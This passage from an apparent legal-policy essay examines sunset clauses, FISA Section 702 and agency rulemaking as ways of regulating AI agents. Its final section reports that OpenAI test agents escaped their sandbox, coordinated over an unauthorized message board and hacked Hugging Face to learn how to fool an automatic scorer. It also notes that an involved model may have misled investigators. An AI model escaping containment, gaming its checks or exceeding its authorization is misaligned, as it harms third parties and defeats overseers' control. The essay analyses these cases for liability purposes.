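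After that, supporters could not get the provisions renewed unchanged at the next deadline, and all three expired on June 1, 2015. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215 and extended the provisions to December 2019. The sunset clause gave reformers leverage, but only after a leak had given them the evidence they needed.

The provisions expired again on March 15, 2020. The House had passed a renewal with some reforms, and the Senate had passed a 77-day extension without any. According to EFF, the House left town without voting on the Senate's version. Congress thus let these powers lapse without deciding to end them. Liu reports that it had not revived them a year later.

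Investigators could still use the provisions in cases that had begun before the deadline. For new investigations, the business-records law reverted to its pre-PATRIOT Act wording, which covered only transport companies, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. A sunset clause can bring back an older law that fits current technology even less well than the expired one.

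### Section 702, from 2007 to 2024

Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad and collect their communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the agencies' procedures for choosing targets and searching what they collect, and can approve collection for up to a year at a time.

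Section 702 grew out of a law that Congress passed in August 2007 to last 180 days. That law let the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reject the government's targeting procedures only if they were clearly erroneous. It expired in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with Section 702, which gave the court a larger role. This is the kind of result supporters of sunset clauses hope for, since a more careful law followed a rushed one within a year.

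The table shows what Congress did at each later deadline. It is based mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

| Expiry date | What Congress did | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2012 | Renewed it for five years | None |
| December 31, 2017 | Renewed it in January 2018, after a short extension, to the end of 2023 | Limits on FBI searches, including a narrow court-order rule |
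| December 31, 2023 | Extended it to April 19, 2024 in the annual defense bill | None |
| April 19, 2024 | Renewed it for two years | Dozens, some limiting surveillance and some expanding it |
| April 20, 2026 | Extended it twice, first for ten days and then to June 12 | No major changes |
| June 12, 2026 | Let it expire | |

Only two of these deadlines led to much revision. Before the 2024 renewal, the government disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched the collected data for Americans' communications on a large scale, including those of people who protested the killing of George Floyd. Supporters of the 2024 law count 56 changes in it, according to CyberScoop. FBI staff now generally need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American's messages, and must record their reasons. Agencies may no longer collect messages that merely mention a target.

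The bill also expanded surveillance. It let agencies collect information on international drug trafficking and required more kinds of companies to help them. The surveillance courts had ruled that one unnamed company fell outside the old definition of a communications provider. Congress responded by adopting a definition that covers almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, apart from places such as homes and restaurants. Senator Mark Warner promised to narrow it, but Congress dropped his fix from a later defense bill, as Brookings recounts. Because the deadline meant that a bill had to pass, people who wanted broader powers could use it as easily as reformers could.

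Some of the limits seem to have worked. FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. The surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general both credited the 2024 law with at least some of the improvement in compliance.

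The 2018 renewal achieved less. It required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in a small set of criminal investigations. The rule was in force for six years, until the next renewal, and Goitein (2026), a critic of the program at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI never complied with it. In 2024 Congress replaced the rule with a ban on most searches that look only for evidence of a crime.

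### The lapse of 2026

By April 2026, lawmakers from both parties were refusing to renew Section 702 unless the FBI had to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. A similar proposal had failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote. Congress extended the deadline twice. Two days before the June deadline, *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) set out EFF's position that Congress should either add the warrant requirement or let Section 702 expire.

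Democratic support for renewal then collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. A last attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, and Section 702 expired on June 12. It is reasonable to ask who will use a surveillance power, but this dispute over personnel was not the review of evidence that a sunset clause is supposed to produce.

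Section 702 had also formally lapsed for some hours in 2024. CERL, a center on ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the Senate passed that year's renewal shortly after the law expired at midnight on April 19, and the renewal became law on April 20. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, nevertheless wrote that the section was about to expire for the first time. Collection did not have to stop in 2024 because the court had approved another year of it on April 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024). The 2026 lapse is the first that Congress did not end within a day.

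It did not stop collection either, because a transition clause keeps the court's approvals in force until they run out. The court had reportedly approved a further year in March 2026, so agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. They can also still compel companies to help. Judges may still have to decide what effect a law has after it expires, as in 2008, when the surveillance court held that it could still enforce a directive the government had sent to a company before the 180-day law expired.

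If Congress has not acted by March, agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, far too many for a court to consider one at a time. The end of the statute could also leave the executive branch writing its own rules. Before the lapse, two Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

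In early December 2026, Congress had still not restored Section 702. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill before January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of renewal, warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal before January without major reforms. Both sides expected the outcome to depend heavily on which Congress voted.

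### Do deadlines bring real review?

The history of surveillance law suggests that a deadline is most useful when new evidence has already come out. Snowden's documents preceded the 2015 reforms, and the disclosures about FBI searches preceded those of 2024. In 2012, with no comparable disclosure, Congress renewed Section 702 unchanged. Deadlines may also encourage agencies to follow the rules while Congress is watching, as Brookings suggests, although Goitein's evidence counts against this.

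Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who favors sunset clauses, concedes in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that they often disappoint. He explains that legislators can win over a bill's opponents by promising a proper review later, but if the political mood changes or the review leaves out important information, the temporary law becomes permanent. The 14 PATRIOT Act provisions may be an example, since the promise of an end date made them easier to accept in 2001.

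Review can also work without an expiry date. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 of their own regulations and changed very few. But a 2014 study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases. Frazier takes this as a sign that the results of reviews depend heavily on how seriously an administration treats them. Comparing agencies with Congress is a little unfair to Congress, because an agency can amend its own regulations without winning a vote in two chambers.

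### Proposals for AI laws

Dickinson and Frazier would leave most disputes about AI to the common law. Where the common law has gaps, they want narrow, temporary statutes that combine a sunset clause, a sunrise clause and a required review. They worry that companies and regulators build routines around a statute, which then survives because changing it is inconvenient.

Frazier's example is a rule requiring truck drivers to place warning triangles on the road near a stopped truck. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so its operator might have to pay someone to ride along. An expiry date would have forced lawmakers to consider whether flashing lights would be enough. They might have kept the rule anyway, since some unions support it.

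To make the review more serious, Frazier also suggests that a law should state in advance how legislators will judge it, and that outside researchers, such as the AI law centers at several universities, could do the evaluation. Legislators would also have to choose the length of the first term and the size of the majority needed to renew. If they leave these terms vague, companies will not know whether to redesign their products for a law that may soon expire.

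California's privacy agency fell behind its deadlines for writing rules under a new privacy law, and a court delayed enforcement. Frazier thinks the legislature should have used a sunrise clause to postpone the law's obligations until the agency had hired enough staff. A regulator for AI agents could easily have the same trouble, but every month of delay adds to the lag.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will write such laws, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Section 702 seems to justify their doubt. Congress had two years to prepare for its April 2026 deadline and still needed two emergency extensions.

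### A two-year ban on hidden commissions

Suppose Congress forbids the provider of a shopping agent from steering users toward shops that pay it a commission, and the ban expires after two years. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months, they will double about 5.6 times in that period. By the time Congress reviews the ban, agents may negotiate prices with one another, and "commission" may no longer describe how their providers make money.

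A six-month term would cover only one or two doublings, but Congress would have to vote twice a year on one small part of consumer law. It would probably do what it did in April 2026 and extend the ban unchanged. Ohm's objection to fixed dates also applies, since the review would come on schedule whether or not anything relevant had happened.

Who gains if Congress does nothing matters more than the length of the term. When the two years are up, providers who want the ban to end need only block the renewal bill in one chamber. They could also demand a weaker ban in return for letting it continue, much as EFF demanded a warrant rule as a condition of renewing Section 702.

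Section 702 gives the state a power that it loses if Congress deadlocks over renewal, and the government is well placed to argue for getting it back. In November 2026 the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director jointly asked Congress to restore the section. The commission ban, by contrast, restrains companies for the benefit of millions of shoppers, each of whom saves a dollar or two. Few of them would know that the ban was about to expire, and no official's job would depend on renewing it.

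A sunset clause therefore requires the people who benefit from a law to justify keeping it, even if they cannot organize to do so. This objection is weaker when a law has a powerful beneficiary. If Congress required agents to identify themselves to websites, Amazon would lobby hard for renewal and Perplexity might lobby against it.

After the ban expired, shoppers would have to rely on existing contract and consumer law, and few would sue over such small losses. Letting the ban expire would therefore be a poor way to return the subject to the courts.

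A better design for the commission ban would keep the deadline but leave the ban in force if Congress failed to agree. Before the deadline, outside researchers would report on criteria written into the law, such as whether shoppers pay less. Special procedures would then guarantee a recorded vote in each chamber on keeping, changing or repealing the ban, so that neither chamber could avoid deciding by leaving town, as the House did in 2020. Congress already uses similar fast-track procedures for some trade agreements.

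Strictly speaking, this is a review clause with a compulsory vote. It doesn't shift the burden of proof, which suits surveillance powers better than consumer protections, but it still requires a fresh look at the evidence. Its main drawback is that deadlock could preserve an outdated ban, just as inaction preserved the 180-day email rule. Congress could reduce that risk by letting an agency suspend the ban if the researchers found that it no longer helped shoppers.

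## Agency rulemaking

Congress could also let an agency write the ban on hidden commissions. An ordinary federal rule takes about as long as a lawsuit that goes through an appeal, even though agencies have full-time staff and don't need a majority in two chambers. The fastest rules tend to come from agencies that Congress has excused from the ordinary procedure.

### From statute to final rule

Rulemaking starts when Congress delegates power to an agency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can write rules that define unfair or deceptive business practices. Steering shoppers toward shops in exchange for secret payments from those shops could well be such a practice.

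The agency then drafts a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it must publish the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and let anyone comment, typically for 30 to 60 days. It has to consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The White House usually reviews important rules before the proposal is published and again before the final version is published.

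People harmed by an agency rule can sue. A court will strike down the rule if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring an important problem. Agencies therefore spend much of their time assembling a record they can defend in court.

Rulemaking takes years. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules from start to finish. They took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14. The FTC has to follow extra steps, such as informal hearings, when it writes rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Jeffrey Lubbers, a scholar of administrative law, found in 2015 that these rules had taken 5.57 years on average, compared with 2.94 years for the FTC's rules under the ordinary procedure. At the current rate, agents' time horizons would double about eight times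 in 2.94 years and about 15 times in 5.57 years.

Even the shorter rulemaking period is slightly longer than the 33.9 months that the median federal appeal takes from first filing to final ruling. But a rule has a greater effect than an appellate ruling because it applies throughout the country.

### Faster routes

An agency can skip the proposal and the comments if it has "good cause", meaning that these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An emergency or a trivial correction can qualify. The agency may then issue an interim final rule, which binds people immediately while the agency collects comments and decides whether to change anything. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had skipped the proposal, for good cause or other reasons, for about 35% of major rules published between 2003 and 2010. They often invited comments afterwards but did not always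 respond to them.

An interim rule can last for years. In January 2021 the Commerce Department issued one on how it would review technology deals involving companies tied to foreign adversaries, and it published the final version nearly four years later (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024).

### Chenery and the choice between rules and cases

Many agencies can also make law by deciding individual cases. The leading decision is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange this stock for shares in the new company, although no rule had forbidden the purchases. The managers argued that the SEC should have made a general rule first.

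The Supreme Court held that the choice between making a rule and deciding case by case lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". The Court said an agency might prefer to decide case by case when it could not have foreseen a problem, does not yet know enough to commit to a firm rule, or faces a problem that varies too much for a general rule to capture.

The Ninth Circuit ruled narrowly on Comet for similar reasons, so a regulator of AI agents might also work case by case. Unlike a judge, it could choose which companies to pursue and, after enough cases, write the pattern up as a rule. The FTC has policed online privacy largely through individual complaints, most of which ended in settlements. Other companies study these settlements for guidance, though the settlements don't bind them.

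Agencies now find it harder to punish people through their own in-house proceedings. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when it seeks fines. An agency in that position has to sue in an ordinary court and wait for the case to be heard.

### CALEA, from telephone switches to the internet

In the early 1990s the FBI feared that digital telephone switches and mobile phones would prevent it from carrying out wiretap orders. Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telecommunications carriers to build networks that police could tap. The act exempted "information services", and a House committee report gave internet service providers as an example. But the act let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extend this requirement to any service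 that had replaced "a substantial portion" of local telephone service, if doing so was in the public interest.

Even applying the law to telephones was slow. Congress left the technical standards to the industry and asked the FCC to settle disputes. The FBI wanted more capabilities than the industry's standard provided, and in 1999 the FCC ordered most of them. A year later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, sent several back because the FCC had not justified them properly. Carriers had to provide the last of the capabilities by June 30, 2002, almost eight years after Congress passed the law.

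The extension to the internet went faster.

| Date | Step | Months since the petition |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration ask the FCC for a rule | 0 |
| August 2004 | The FCC publishes a proposal | 5 |
| August 2005 | The FCC votes to cover broadband, and internet calling services that connect to the telephone network | 17 |
| May 2006 | The FCC decides who pays and confirms the deadline | 26 |
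| June 2006 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the rule by two votes to one | 27 |
| May 2007 | Companies must comply | 38 |

The FCC took 17 months to make a national rule, half as long as the median appeal, and a court reviewed the rule before anyone had to obey it. However, the rule lagged the technology by much more than 17 months, because cable companies had been selling broadband since about 1996. Like a court, the FCC acted after someone asked it to.

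Paul Ohm, who opposed technology-neutral surveillance laws, complained that Congress had hardly considered the internet when it passed CALEA. The committee report strengthens his complaint, since it suggests that legislators who did consider the internet meant to exclude it. The FCC's best answer was the replacement clause, which Congress must have written because it expected something to supplant the telephone. The clause fits internet calls well, but to cover broadband the FCC had to make the strained argument that a fast connection replaced the telephone line people had used to dial in to the internet. Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, thought that broadband fell within the exemption.

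The procedure did give people a chance to object. The FCC had to publish its plan, and universities that feared having to rebuild their campus networks could comment and then sue. They lost, but the court noted that CALEA exempts private networks, which removed much of their worry.

The rule also left out computer-to-computer calls that bypassed the telephone network, as on early versions of Skype. The FBI later pushed unsuccessfully for legislation to close such gaps.

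### New limits on agencies

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's rule under *Chevron* (1984), under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron*, including the one on CALEA, still stand. But an agency that adopted a similar rule today would have to persuade judges that its reading of the statute was the best one, and Judge Edwards's dissenting view might prevail.

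*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for an agency to change its interpretation of a statute. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored the classification in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, relying on *Loper Bright*, ruled that broadband is an information service. Regulated companies get a steadier rule, but the agency loses much of its power to update an old statute by reinterpreting it.

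The major questions doctrine also limits agency rulemaking. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. If the FTC used its general consumer protection powers to require a license for every AI agent, the requirement would probably fail this test. It would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge if a new statute provided for licenses.

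Agencies have also become less independent of the president. In three orders in 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of independent agencies, including an FTC commissioner, while lawsuits over the dismissals continued. This matters more for a rule from the FTC than for one from the Commerce Department, because the president could already dismiss the commerce secretary.

### The chip rule of November 2026

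Few of these constraints slow export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed an interim final rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

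*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on the bureau's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

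The Bureau of Industry and Security could move quickly because the export control statute exempts it from giving notice, taking comments and delaying a rule's effective date. The bureau (2026) cited that exemption in a January rule on chip sales to China. The same section of the statute also rules out the usual way of challenging a rule in court. Congress is unlikely to give the same exemptions to a regulator of AI shopping agents.

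The rule came quickly only after the government had decided to act. The bureau said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It began restricting AI chips in October 2022 but did not close the rental loophole for another four years. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Solove's complaint that Congress waits for dramatic events may apply to agencies too.

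The rule's drafting is better than its timing. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips among several sites, because data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes. It exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, because the bureau does not consider these systems a comparable threat. A separate license requirement covers five countries where chips are likely to be diverted, and the secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting one other senior official.

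The bureau will consider license applications case by case. Licensing therefore combines rulemaking and adjudication. A general rule determines who must apply, and officials then judge each application on its facts before any harm occurs, whereas a court usually judges afterwards.

### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three serious proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced models, were before Congress, and none had passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, though the proposals differ in the powers they would delegate.

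| Bill | Distinctive powers | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version) | The fewest: no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approving each advanced model before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Setting safety standards, limiting how fast capabilities grow, requiring human oversight | Government evaluators inside the companies |

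The original FRONTIER Act, dated July 23, set duties according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors of the newer SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the text was still a discussion draft two weeks later.

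Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the current rate, time horizons would double about four times during that wait. The secretary of commerce could meanwhile issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but each order would deal with only one danger. The delay also includes the time Congress takes to give an agency the power to act. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

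States could fill some of the gap, because none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many of them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

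None of the three proposals would settle *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because they deal with dangerous models, not with who may access a website. The closest provision, in the SAFE AI Act, makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but it wouldn't apply because Perplexity intended its assistant to shop on Amazon.

### Who updates the definitions

If Congress passed a law on AI agents, it would have to define them, and the definition would start to become outdated. In *Legal considerations for defining "frontier model"* (2024), LawAI recommended that a statute expressly authorize an agency to update such a definition. Without that authorization, a court might conclude under *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine that the agency lacked the power to do so. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to leave the meaning of a particular term to an agency.

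If a statute on shopping agents accidentally covered screen readers, the agency could exclude them without waiting for Congress to act or for a blind customer to sue. It could also extend the statute to designs that nobody had thought of. The European Commission has a roughly similar power over the EU's compute threshold.

An agency's power to update definitions is of little use if each update takes three years. Congress would need to provide a shorter procedure for definitions, perhaps with 30 days for comment and a deadline for the final text. Congress would also be wise to let the agency change only who the law covers, not what they must do. Otherwise the agency could rewrite the law by updating a definition.

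### Capture, expertise and reversal

The oldest objection to agencies is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but companies can pay people to do it well. Jason and Susan Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters.

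Companies can also try to shape the delegation itself, since they would not need to capture a regulator that began with weak powers. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent.

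Even a partly captured agency may be better than waiting for a lawsuit or for Congress when harms are small and widespread, as with hidden commissions. The FTC can investigate without a plaintiff, and it employs staff to look for such practices.

The case for agencies also assumes that they have experts. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, would have to keep up with every major release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, comments on a proposed framework that would require testing before release. It warns that CAISI could enforce this requirement only as far as its staff and tools allowed. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This favors the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress funds it.

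An agency's experts may not be the ones who write its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. These bodies may know a good deal about chips, but Congress had given the Commerce Department the job of administering export controls.

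The risk of political reversal is the most serious of these objections, because the speed that makes agencies attractive also lets them quickly undo their own rules. In September 2025 the bureau extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses already on its restricted lists. The Federal Register (2025) records that the bureau suspended this extension for a year from November 10, less than six weeks after publishing it. Nothing about the technology or the companies had changed. The suspension followed trade talks between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* (2025).

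A rule can also remain formally in place after an agency abandons it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally rescind it until the chip rule of November 2026. For those 18 months, companies had to guess which parts still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes one such question, whether an older license requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A year after abandoning the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the requirement did apply.

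An agency that must follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure cannot easily reverse itself, because repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one. This protects a company that has redesigned its AI agent to comply, but a mistaken rule could also stay in force for years while the agency prepares a replacement.

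## One incident judged under each kind of rule

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test. Neither a user nor anyone at OpenAI had asked them to. That makes the incident a hard case for courts, technology-neutral statutes, sunset clauses and agency rules.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got past both barriers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face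 cut them off on July 13 and disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its part on July 21.

OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

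OpenAI had told each agent to break into a particular piece of software through one specified weakness. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The check they were trying to get around was not part of OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack did not improve their scores.

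METR found that agents recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. But they were also receiving assignments from other agents, and may have taken those assignments for instructions. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

This evidence has limits that would matter to a judge. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. They did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is central to California's case.

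### California's lawsuit

State officials reacted within weeks. Attorneys general from Iowa and other states wrote to OpenAI on August 4 (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. California is asking for civil penalties and orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. Boone (2026) reports in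 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices.

Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

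OpenAI's account helps Bonta show that the escape was foreseeable. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. These signs make it hard to argue that nobody could have expected an escape, though warning signs are easier to spot afterwards.

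The case has barely begun. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only Bonta's description of the lawsuit. OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. It is also uncertain whether nuisance law applies. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid sales.

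### Who broke in?

California's claims concern how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public, so the state may be able to win without showing that the break-in was legally OpenAI's own act. Hugging Face would have to address that question if it sued under the CFAA, which applies only to someone who accesses a computer "intentionally".

The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks that a person who did what the agents did would probably have violated the CFAA, but that the lack of a human operator complicates matters. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also treats the company's liability as an open question.

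In the Ninth Circuit's Comet case, a user directed the agent, so the ruling doesn't settle this incident. The court's statement that an agent is a tool and not a person may even hurt Hugging Face, because a tool has no intentions for a court to attribute to its owner, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack.

OpenAI would be more likely to be held liable if a court treated the agents like employees. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the view that the company would be liable if a human employee had broken in. Employers can be liable even for acts they have forbidden, if the worker was doing the job at the time, and these agents' job was hacking. Still, this rule is much harder to apply to 700 agents taking assignments from one another than to Dean Ball's example of a furniture mover who stops to buy a lottery ticket.

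Anthropic's incidents show why a company's liability should not depend on what its agents understood. Cohen and colleagues note that at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of three organizations during similar tests. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) it faulted them for discounting evidence that they were not. A court that looked for guilty knowledge in the agents' reasoning might hold OpenAI liable and Anthropic not, although both companies ran agents that entered other organizations' systems.

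Courts applying negligence law avoid most of these problems by asking whether the company took reasonable care. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), draws a comparison to a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from what happened without examining the software.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, lists AB 316 and the CFAA among the laws that companies running agents should worry about.

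A new technology-neutral statute could answer the question directly. The sentence tested earlier, which forbids anyone to cause software to act on another person's computer without permission, would make OpenAI liable because it launched the agents. This is harsher than negligence, since OpenAI would be liable however careful it had been. The agents also used a cloud environment rented by someone else as a base for the attack. That customer was a victim, but their machine was part of the chain of causes, so it is unclear whether the sentence would make them liable too.

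### What was in force, and how fast it could work

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, took effect on January 1, 2026, less than a year before the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes safety evaluations of this kind. So it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California could at least plead nuisance, which has been in the Civil Code since 1872.

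A sunset clause would not have closed that gap by July. If SB 53 had a two-year sunset, legislators would have to revisit the reporting rule by the end of 2027, with the attack as evidence. That would be useful, but they can amend the law sooner anyway. With a six-month sunset, the deadline would have fallen just before the attack, when opponents of renewal could have said that nothing had gone wrong.

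No federal agency had a general rule on how developers must contain agents during tests, but the government did have faster powers. In June, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Lawfare editor Alan Rozenshtein has called this a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems.

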